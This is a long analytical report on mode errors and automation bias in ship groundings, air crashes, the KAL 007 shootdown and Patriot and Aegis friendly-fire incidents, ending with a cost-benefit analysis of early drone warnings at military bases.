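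The head of the navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, said the report had exposed a gap between "work as imagined and work as done", according to NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). Even so, three officers face a court martial. NZDF's *Charges laid in relation to the loss of HMNZS Manawanui* (2026) announced the charges in March but gave no trial date. PINA reported that the allegations include the officer of the watch's failure to take manual control in time. The captain's lawyer said the captain would defend the charges against her. The Court of Inquiry had no power to find anyone guilty.

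### USS John S. McCain: steering from the wrong console

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the crowded Singapore Strait. A helmsman was controlling both steering and speed from one console. At 5:19, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain ordered that the helmsman keep the steering and that a second sailor at the next console, the lee helm, control the propellers.

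While transferring control of the propellers to another console, a sailor unintentionally transferred the steering as well. This happened at 5:20:39, according to Professional Mariner, which used the timeline from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) explains that steering was available throughout, but the software was taking steering commands from the other console.

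The steering system was in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against one station taking control by accident. The crew misunderstood the system and did not know which console had the steering, a mistake that this mode made easier to make.

A similar misunderstanding turned the ship towards the tanker. The lee helm had separate throttles for the port and starboard propellers, and the crew had not linked them. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor slowed only the port propeller. For more than a minute, the faster starboard propeller pushed the bow to the left. From 5:23 the crew spent 26 seconds shifting control between stations. As they tried to recover, the emergency steering station at the stern briefly turned the rudder to the left, which made the turn worse.

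The tanker hit the destroyer's left side just before 5:24 and tore open a compartment where sailors were sleeping. Ten died and 48 were injured. The destroyer did not return to operations until June 2020.

The crew could have seen from the displays which station had control. They could also have pressed an emergency override button without knowing what was wrong. The NTSB concluded, in findings published by PassageMaker, that pressing it would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision. According to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, the destroyer could still have cleared the tanker until about 30 seconds before impact. The crew therefore had nearly three minutes after the transfer to press the button, about as long as the *Manawanui*'s crew had.

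The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It listed the crew's loss of situation awareness and the use of backup manual mode as contributing factors. US Navy investigators found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency. People disagree about how much blame belongs to those who designed and bought the console, but the NTSB found that its touch-screen design made the errors more likely, as gCaptain reported.

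The tanker was on autopilot too. The Singaporean inquiry, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), notes that the tanker's company required manual steering in the strait and five people on the bridge, but only three were there. The tanker's captain saw the destroyer turn across his path and assumed that it would pass safely ahead. He did not move the engine control to stop until 40 seconds after the collision.

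The tanker's captain probably could not have done much better. The Singaporean investigators called the tanker's actions insufficient to avoid the collision, but the NTSB concluded that he could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time. The destroyer was not broadcasting its identity and position through AIS, the ship-tracking system, and its crew did not radio nearby ships to say they thought they had lost steering, although the steering procedure required it. Had they done so, the captain would have known not to rely on the destroyer moving out of his way.

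### Helios 522: one horn for two warnings

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens and Prague with 121 people aboard. An automatic system normally keeps the cabin at a safe pressure by opening and closing a valve. Before the flight, engineers had switched the system to manual to test for leaks and left it there, with the valve partly open. The Greek air accident investigation board's 2006 report found that the pilots missed the setting during their preflight preparations and in two later checklists. They took off with the system still in manual.

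At 9:12 am, five minutes after take-off, a horn sounded as the aircraft climbed through about 12,000 feet. The 737 used the same horn to warn that the aircraft was not correctly set for take-off when on the ground, and that cabin pressure was too low when in the air. The pilots took it for the take-off warning, although that warning cannot sound in flight, and kept climbing.

At about 9:14 the passengers' oxygen masks dropped, which lit a warning light in the cockpit. Another light showed that the equipment was not getting enough cooling air, because the air in the cabin was thin. The captain radioed the company about the take-off warning and the cooling. A ground engineer later recalled asking him whether the pressurisation panel was set to automatic. The captain responded by asking where to find the circuit breakers for the cooling system.

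Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often before a person feels unwell, so the longer the pilots worked on the wrong problem, the less able they were to recognise and correct their mistake. The last radio contact with the captain was at 9:20, less than eight minutes after the horn. The autopilot levelled off at 34,000 feet, followed the programmed route to the Athens area and entered a holding pattern near the island of Kea.

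On the ground, this looked like a possible hijacking. According to press chronologies, the Greek air force received an alert at 10:24, then heard at 10:47 that the problem seemed to be solved. The order to intercept came at 10:55. Two F-16 fighters took off at 11:05 and reached the airliner at 11:24. They took off ten minutes after the order, within NATO's usual 15, so most of the delay came in the 95 minutes between the captain's last call and the order.

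The fighter pilots could identify the aircraft, look inside and try to attract attention. At 11:32 one reported that the captain's seat was empty, that someone in the co-pilot's seat was slumped over the controls, and that oxygen masks were hanging in the cabin. This was strong evidence against a hijacking. At 11:49 he saw a man without a mask enter the cockpit and sit in the captain's seat, but could not get the attention of the man, who was a flight attendant. One engine ran out of fuel at 11:50 and the other at noon. The aircraft crashed into hills near Grammatiko at 12:03, killing everyone aboard.

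The fighters could not supply oxygen or take over the controls. Their pilots could in principle have shot the airliner down, but only to protect people on the ground. An earlier launch would have told the authorities sooner what was wrong, and might have let the fighter pilots signal to the attendant while the airliner had more fuel, if he had already reached the cockpit. By then the airliner's pilots had long been unconscious, and their time to act had run out about an hour and three-quarters before the fighters took off.

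The Greek board named the missed switch, the misread warnings and the pilots' loss of consciousness as direct causes. It also found weaknesses in the airline's management and its regulator's oversight, and judged that Boeing had done too little after earlier pressurisation incidents on the same type of aircraft.

### Korean Air Lines 007: five hours on the wrong heading

Unlike the pilots of Helios 522, who misunderstood an alarm, the crew of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 apparently never suspected that anything was wrong. The Boeing 747 left Anchorage for Seoul at 13:00 GMT on 31 August 1983 with 269 people aboard. Its planned route ran close to Soviet airspace off the Kamchatka peninsula.

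The autopilot could follow this route using the inertial navigation system (INS), which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, or it could hold a compass heading. The United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) published its first report in 1983 without the flight recorders, which the Soviet Union had recovered and kept secret. Russia later released the recordings, and ICAO used them in its 1993 report to establish that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading of 245° from soon after take-off until the attack.

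The report gives two possible explanations. The crew may have left the autopilot in heading mode or selected INS mode when the aircraft was more than 7.5 nautical miles from its planned track. Beyond that distance, INS mode was armed but not active. The switch would have pointed to INS while the autopilot kept holding the old heading, which would make the error easy to miss.

The crew believed they were on their route and reported reaching waypoints that they were actually missing by a growing distance. About 50 minutes after take-off, near Bethel in western Alaska, the aircraft was about 12 nautical miles north of its track. The crew could have checked its position against the radio beacon there or used the navigation system's display of distance from the track. Later they had trouble reaching controllers by radio and asked another Korean airliner behind them to relay messages. When the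 two crews compared winds, they found a marked difference. Each of these signs had an innocent explanation, and a crew that trusts its navigation has little reason to connect them.

Nobody corrected the error in more than five hours, and by the end the airliner was more than 500 km off course. ICAO concluded that this indicated a lack of situational awareness and poor coordination in the cockpit. It found no evidence that the crew had left their route deliberately.

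### From a navigation error to a shootdown

The Soviet forces, by contrast, had a real intruder on their radars and had to identify it. A US Air Force RC-135, a four-engined reconnaissance aircraft, had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and Soviet controllers assumed the new track was also an RC-135. Fighters failed to intercept the intruder over Kamchatka. It left Soviet airspace, crossed the Sea of Okhotsk and headed for the island of Sakhalin.

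According to transcripts that Russia gave ICAO, one general said they had to find out whether the aircraft was civilian. General Anatoly Kornukov, who commanded an air base on Sakhalin, dismissed the possibility because the aircraft had flown over Kamchatka without identifying itself. A lost airliner could have done the same. The aircraft also did not reply to the fighter's coded identification signal, but a Korean airliner had no equipment to answer it.

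Gennady Osipovich, the pilot of the Soviet Su-15 fighter, had the airliner in sight for about a quarter of an hour. He reported that its navigation lights were on and its strobe was flashing, which would be odd for a spy plane. He fired warning bursts from his cannon, but without tracer rounds the airliner's crew probably could not see them. Nobody called the airliner on the international emergency frequency. The airliner slowed as it climbed to a new altitude with permission from Tokyo's controllers, and the Soviet side took this for evasion. Osipovich then shot it down, killing everyone aboard, and reported at 18:26 GMT that he had destroyed the target.

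In interviews years later, Osipovich said he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian type of aircraft. He said he had not told his controllers because they had not asked. If his recollection is right, he had the information that would have stopped the attack, but the people who gave the order never received it. They also had little time, because an airliner crosses southern Sakhalin in less than ten minutes and would soon have left Soviet airspace.

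ICAO concluded that the Soviet command had assumed the aircraft was an RC-135 and ordered its destruction without making exhaustive efforts to identify it, although some doubt apparently remained. In a proper interception, a fighter would have flown alongside the 747 in view of its crew. This would have let the fighter pilot identify the airliner and shown its crew that they were badly off course. If the Soviet Union had let the aircraft leave, it would have lost a chance to enforce its sovereignty, but the navigation error itself had hurt nobody.

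### Why these delays differ from unchecked alerts

The cases differ greatly in how long the error stayed hidden and how long the crew then had to correct it.

| Case | Before the first clear sign | From that sign to the loss | When the crew corrected the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manawanui* | 1 min 39 s in autopilot | 3 min 12 s to the grounding | Almost 10 minutes after the grounding |
| *John S. McCain* | Seconds | About 3 minutes to the collision | Too late to clear the tanker |
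| Helios 522 | From before take-off until the horn | Under 8 minutes to the captain's last call | Never |
| Korean Air Lines 007 | About 50 minutes, until Bethel | More than 4½ hours to the attack | Never |

More time did not reliably help. The Korean crew had by far the most time but did not use it, because nothing made them doubt the autopilot. The two ships' crews knew within about a minute that something was wrong, but blamed the machinery. In all four cases, the crew could have corrected the error with a switch or button within reach. Four disasters are not enough to tell how often mode errors cause harm, because crews presumably catch most of these errors within seconds and nobody investigates those cases.

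The *Manawanui*'s officers needed only to find out whether their own autopilot was on, so neither a better sensor nor a stricter alert threshold would have helped them. A base operator, by contrast, can check an unknown track carefully and still be unsure what it is.

Taking manual control unnecessarily also does less harm than firing unnecessarily. Unlike an operator deciding whether to shoot, the officer of the watch on the *Manawanui* needed no one's permission to switch to manual control, and would have lost almost nothing if the autopilot had already been off. It therefore makes sense for a crew whose controls do not respond to take manual control first and diagnose the fault afterwards. The Soviet commanders in 1983 could not safely act first, because nobody could undo a missile shot.

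The time a crew takes to first act can also be misleading. At Tower 22, the watch did nothing about the unknown object on its radar. The crews of the *Manawanui* and the *John S. McCain* began to act within about a minute, so they would have scored as quick in an exercise that timed only their first action. But their actions had little chance of working until someone corrected the control mode or moved steering control back, and on the *Manawanui* each increase in power drove the ship faster towards the reef.

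## The opposite failure: firing on a classification that nobody checked

In March 2003, a US Army crew in Kuwait noticed a track that looked threatening and acted on it within about a minute, which the watch at Tower 22 would fail to do nearly 21 years later. The crew's missile destroyed a British aircraft and killed both men aboard. The soldiers did not know that the track on their screen was a friendly aircraft, and working faster would not have helped them.

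They were operating Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats and an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the radar picture is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. The Army changed its position after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to work through every step. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for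 Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that Army guidance had made automatic the default by 2002.

### A Tornado on its way home

The British aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. At 2:48 am local time on 23 March, the Tornado had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, appeared and seemed to be coming straight at them.

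The computer assigned that label by comparing the track's flight profile with stored criteria. Programmers had made these broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles used worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have used much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew did check once, by sending the coded signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, and got no reply. But the lack of a reply was already among the computer's criteria, so the check gave them little new information. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that did not show in the cockpit. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, though the Tornado would not have answered that signal either if its whole transponder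 had lost power.

The crew would have needed other units to provide independent evidence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew also had no data link showing the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

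According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators. The figures may measure different things, such as the duration of the track and of the final decision. A crew working at the pace of the earlier worked example would finish noticing and checking a track within one minute only 36% of the time, and almost never within ten seconds.

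Yet waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's flight path changed. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not the specific threats from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

The crew could not wait indefinitely, because a real missile would have struck their radar and perhaps killed them. If such a missile would kill six people and shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill two, firing saves lives on average when the chance that the track is a missile exceeds one in four. This low threshold helps to explain why an army might prefer to fire early.

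The label probably did not meet even that standard, because hostile missiles were so rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. US Patriot crews fired at 11 supposed missiles during the war, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The only target they engaged as an "anti-radiation missile" was one of those aircraft, the Tornado.

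US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but said the rules were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

### An F/A-18 and an order to get ready

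Allied pilots feared Patriot, whose radars often locked on to their aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed him near Karbala as he flew his F/A-18C back from a mission.

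By then, commanders had put the launchers on standby while keeping the system in automatic mode, apparently because they wanted a second look before any shot. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In Hawley's account, the system next reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead.

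This was a mode error like the one on the *Manawanui*. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The safeguard made the mistake possible because it gave an order to prepare the same effect as an order to fire.

In its official account, a summary published in December 2004, Central Command said that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the summary did not explain which procedures were violated or why the batteries made the mistake. The summary took more than 20 months to appear, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

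If the system tracked White's jet and mislabelled it, the crews had a real aircraft to identify, but if the track was false, nothing was there to answer an identification signal, and the lack of a reply would have seemed to confirm the classification. Both versions may be partly right. Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when several operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

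An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft, and says they did what the Army had trained them to do. The published summary has too little detail for outsiders to reconcile his claim about training with the finding of broken procedures.

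The Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain that permission, so the new rule removed the danger of firing too soon but created a danger of firing too late. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control the Army later added, called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents.

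### What Hawley's team found

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, asked how Patriot crews could be vigilant at the right moment when the job consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, not another dissection of each operator's actions. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing specialists around Fort Bliss in Texas, and watching crews train and operate the system.

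The phrase most often associated with the project, "unwarranted trust in automation", is Vane's. Armed Forces Journal quotes him as concerned that crews had such trust, lacked vigilance and were not aware of what their displays showed. Hawley's 2007 report uses the stronger phrase "absolute trust in automation".

The team traced this trust to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but programmers did not fully correct the problem and trainers did not tell crews about it. Crews rehearsed fixed drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

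Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Even if a person must approve each shot, approving whatever the computer proposes adds nothing to the decision. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) therefore define positive human control as deciding whether to shoot through conscious problem-solving, for which pressing the button is not enough. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track.

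More checking can also delay the response to a real missile. In 2003, firing at all 11 supposed missiles stopped nine real ones and destroyed two aircraft. If better-trained crews had rejected one of the two false labels but hesitated too long over one real missile, they would have saved an aircraft and let a missile through. A crew's check helps only if the crew can tell a wrong label from a right one, which takes both expertise and evidence that the computer has not already used.

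Hawley warned of these problems in a 1992 working paper. By his own account, a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him he had predicted everything that happened. A prediction made 11 years beforehand is stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterwards. Hawley concedes that research of this kind is good at predicting which errors people will make but poor at predicting when or how often.

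The published accounts do not include the number of false labels that crews rejected in 2003. If crews rejected many, they were doing more than Hawley's argument implies, and the two shootdowns were exceptions. If they rejected almost none, he is right that the system was effectively automatic. The experiments on automation bias make his reading plausible, but they cannot establish how many false labels these crews rejected.

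### How the Navy uses similar automation

The US Navy's Aegis system performs a similar job from ships. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to see how much an organisation's habits, apart from its equipment, shape automation bias. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of conditions that the crew can activate in the software.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer identifies threats, a person fires | Semi-automatic mode | Auto SM doctrine |
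| Computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | Auto-Special doctrine |
| Who handles a track | Two people in a van at each battery | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Emphasis in training before 2003 | Trust the system and engage early | Rely on people's judgement and expect equipment to fail |

Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's practice as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. Sailors can identify tracks by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the identification equipment might malfunction, and it advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at any aircraft that did not reply.

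According to the same passage of the manual, however, if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed that advice could also have shot down the Tornado. The Navy's crews were larger and more sceptical, but under pressure they were supposed to treat the lack of a correct reply much as the Patriot crew did.

The study also cannot establish which practice is safer. Tens of thousands of friendly flights passed over Patriot batteries in 2003, and the study gives no error rate per track for either system. The Navy also had such a loss in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Navy investigation described in *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed.

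### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong understanding

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about four minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might, but the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate altitudes showing it climbing.

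The crew had reason to expect an attack because intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. The official inquiries concluded that people under stress had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. In terms of situation awareness, the information was available but the crew misunderstood it.

Ding's other explanations concern the display. Aegis showed altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator in the middle of a battle had to remember or write down an earlier reading and compare it with the current one. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the system, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of whether altitude was rising or falling. An operator may also have mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was decreasing, for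 its altitude.

It is also possible that the operators read the right data for the wrong aircraft. A later reconstruction suggests that Aegis, which was sharing tracks with another ship, automatically gave the airliner a new track number. The old number then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have been given that of the Navy aircraft, which was descending. An alert when the number changed might have prevented the confusion.

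Nobody has settled which explanation is right, and several may be. Under any of them, the *Vincennes* crew acted against correct altitude data, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong label. Telling crews to be more sceptical of automation would have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait but not the *Vincennes* crew in the Strait of Hormuz. Both crews needed a quick way to check the system's output against an independent source.

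### Operators or acquisition?

Researchers and investigators disagree about the main cause of these shootdowns. Some emphasise the operators and how the armed forces prepared them. The *Vincennes* inquiries treated human error as the main cause, Central Command's summary cited broken procedures in the F/A-18 case, and Vane began with his crews' vigilance. Research on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft-carrier flight decks, supports this view by showing that experienced people in a careful organisation can run dangerous technology with few accidents.

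Ding instead emphasises how the military buys software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and users try it only near the end, when changing it is expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army had already paid for it and fielded it anyway. Ding also attributes the *John S. McCain*'s confusing steering console to this way of buying software.

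The table tests both accounts by asking what each kind of improvement might have changed.

| Fact | Better training | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria labelled the Tornado a missile | Crew might have doubted the label and waited | Tighter criteria might have prevented the label |
| Tornado's transponder failed unnoticed | Crew might have given less weight to the silence | Cockpit warning would have alerted the aircrew |
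| Battery lacked communications equipment and codes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Interference created a false missile track | Little effect unless crews had practised such cases | Software might have rejected the track |
| "Ready" led to automatic firing | Director might have remembered the mode | Separate consent step would have prevented the shot |
| *Vincennes* crew reported a climb as a descent | Practice under stress might have helped | Climb indicator would have made the error less likely |

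Ding's account is strongest for the *Vincennes* and the F/A-18, where a modest change to the display or controls could have blocked the error whatever the crew's skill. It is weaker for the Tornado. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because the crew had so little time and information. But the British inquiry found that holding fire would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown, and a crew that knew about the misclassification problem would have had a reason to hold fire.

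Neither account covers everything. The missing equipment and codes were deployment failures. So was the Tornado's route, because the return procedures did not take into account the Patriot batteries' positions or the range of their missiles.

Both accounts also rest on selective evidence. Ding points out that military boards tend to avoid examining procurement. The 153-page report on the *Vincennes* mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, so it could hardly have found a fault in how RCA had developed Aegis. Ding's three accidents all involved software developed with the waterfall method, but so did Patriot's nine successful interceptions. The success that Ding contrasts with the accidents, a flight-planning tool that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, was not a weapon. These cases show how late user feedback can lead to an accident, but not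 how much it raises the risk.

The nearest thing to a trial was the Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software, which it had written partly to fix the problems of 2003. Hawley reports that mistaken shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in the test. The crews had completed their training events but had not reached the required standard. Better software was therefore not enough on its own. Nobody tried the old software with expert crews, so the test could not show whether good training alone would have been enough.

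### Friendly fire in 2026

Two recent incidents resemble the Patriot cases, but the public evidence does not connect either to automation. On 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait during an Iranian drone attack, and all six crew members ejected safely. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. Later reports cited unnamed sources who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles (Ryan, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*), but officials had not confirmed this.

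*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the US Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire. The listing confirms friendly fire but doesn't explain why it happened. *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (Antena 3, 2026) relays a claim from the Wall Street Journal's sources that Kuwaiti forces declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. Even if that is accurate, a person could have made the declaration without help from software.

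On 4 December, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and was soon safe. In an initial assessment two days later, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The Egyptian news site Vetogate reported that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to merchant ships and US forces, and that a full investigation was under way.

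Iran's military command had already blamed friendly fire and alleged failures in US guidance and control systems, according to Shafaq News' *Iran*. The command was right about the friendly fire, but it offered no public evidence of a system failure and has an interest in making US forces look incompetent. Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reports that an Iranian news agency had earlier claimed Iran shot the jet down, then retracted the claim.

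"Incorrect targeting" could mean that a pilot misidentified the F-16, that a shared track carried the wrong label, or that a missile aimed at a drone homed in on the F-16 instead. To tell these apart, investigators would need to know what the attacking pilot's display showed, who or what had labelled the track, and whether the F-16 was answering identification signals.

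## Ways to shorten the delay, and what each costs

A warning requires much less evidence than a shot, but at Yavne and Rēzekne the warning was held back for the kind of confirmation that only a shot requires. Of the ways to save time, issuing the warning before that confirmation probably has the smallest drawbacks.

### Warn first, then verify

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and C the cost of a false warning. On average, a warning prevents p × H of harm. At a quiet base nearly all alerts are false, so the average cost is close to C. The rule is therefore:

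warn when p × H > C

Suppose that 2% of alerts are real, that a warning of a real attack would prevent three casualties, and that 350 people shelter for 20 minutes each time. The average warning prevents 0.06 casualties and takes 117 hours of people's time. Preventing one casualty takes about 17 warnings and 1,940 hours, roughly what one person works in a year. Most commanders would accept that loss of time, but they could not fire on the same evidence, because 49 out of 50 shots would be aimed at something harmless.

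Frequent alerts would do harm beyond the hours lost. With five a day, everyone would spend 100 minutes a day in bunkers, and some warnings would come at night. People would also start to ignore the siren. Suppose each false warning makes 1% of those who still respond ignore the siren until the next real attack. After 50 false warnings, 61% would respond, and a real warning would prevent 1.8 casualties instead of three.

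This loss belongs on the cost side of the rule. If d is the share of people each false warning drives away, and another attack is sure to come, the rule becomes:

warn when p × H > C + d × H

In the example, a warning prevents 0.06 casualties now but adds 0.03 casualties to the next attack, which halves the benefit. If d is 2%, the benefit disappears even before counting the time people lose. Nobody appears to have measured d at a military base. In the alarm experiments, students ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, but they were not risking their lives.

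A commander can also reduce the time lost to each false warning. The operator can keep checking while people run to the bunkers, and call them back if the track turns out to be geese. If everyone is back within five minutes, a false warning takes up 29 hours of people's time instead of 117. The danger is that the operator may give the all-clear too early. A milder order, such as putting on helmets and moving away from windows, takes even less time but protects people less.

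For fast drones, the siren may have to sound without waiting for a human decision. A Geran-5 detected at 12 km arrives in 72 seconds, which is too little time for a broadcast order followed by a run to shelter. An automatic siren that sounded two seconds after detection would leave 70 seconds for a 60-second run.

Israel and Latvia have both moved towards earlier warnings. After the Golani attack, Israel's air force widened its alert margins for both towns and military camps, Ynet reported. This did not prevent the failure at Yavne. The inquiry into Yavne called for warnings even without a clear hostile classification, according to i24NEWS, but no alert sounded at Ramon Airport, again because there was no such classification. Wider margins help little if the siren still depends on that classification.

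Guna Gavrilko of Latvia's defence ministry said that warnings should go out as soon as a potential threat arises, before anything crosses the border, according to BB.LV's *Why Latvia Has Not Shot Down a Single Drone Yet*. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes almost seven minutes to cover 20 km, so warning residents when it is 20 km outside the border, rather than when it crosses, gives them that much more time. Gavrilko acknowledged that residents therefore sometimes receive warnings about objects that never enter Latvia. The ministry's advice limits the disruption from these warnings, since it asks people only to stay indoors with two walls between them and the street. Latvia does not appear to have published its false-warning rate or figures on whether people still respond.

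### Helping operators notice and understand

A graded alert can help an operator decide which tracks to check first. In a 2014 experiment, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared ordinary alarms with alarms that also showed how likely a fault was. People with the graded alarms trusted the system more, responded to more of its alarms and performed better on both the alarm task and a second task they did at the same time.

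At the illustrative site with a radar and a camera classifier, an alert from both sensors has about a one-in-four chance of being real, but one from the radar alone has only about a one-in-500 chance. Sheltering only when both sensors alert avoids most false warnings, but a tenth of the hostile drones the radar flags produce only a radar alert, which operators will learn to ignore.

Showing operators a system's changing confidence can also help them correct a mistake. In a flight-simulator study published in 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave instructor pilots an aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw its confidence rise and fall as they flew. The pilots who saw the changing confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. The benefit depends on the confidence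 figure being accurate. A classifier that was not trained on a new model of drone may label it a bird with high confidence.

Displays can also show recent changes, such as the climb that the *Vincennes* crew misread. After an interruption, an operator needs this help for every track. St. John and Smallman tested a table that listed significant changes as they happened and linked each entry to the aircraft on the map. People with the table found changes faster and missed fewer than people with only the map.

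Someone has to define "significant" in advance, so the table can hide a change the designer did not think of. It may also save little time. In the worked example, halving the recovery time after each interruption from 20 seconds to 10 lowers the share of late warnings only from 24% to 22%. The table would help more by showing operators changes they would otherwise have missed.

A camera that turns automatically to an unknown track speeds up verification. If it cut the crew's median time from 80 seconds to 60, the share of late warnings would fall from 19% to 11%. The 20-second reduction is a guess, because no published experiment seems to have measured how much time this saves in base defence.

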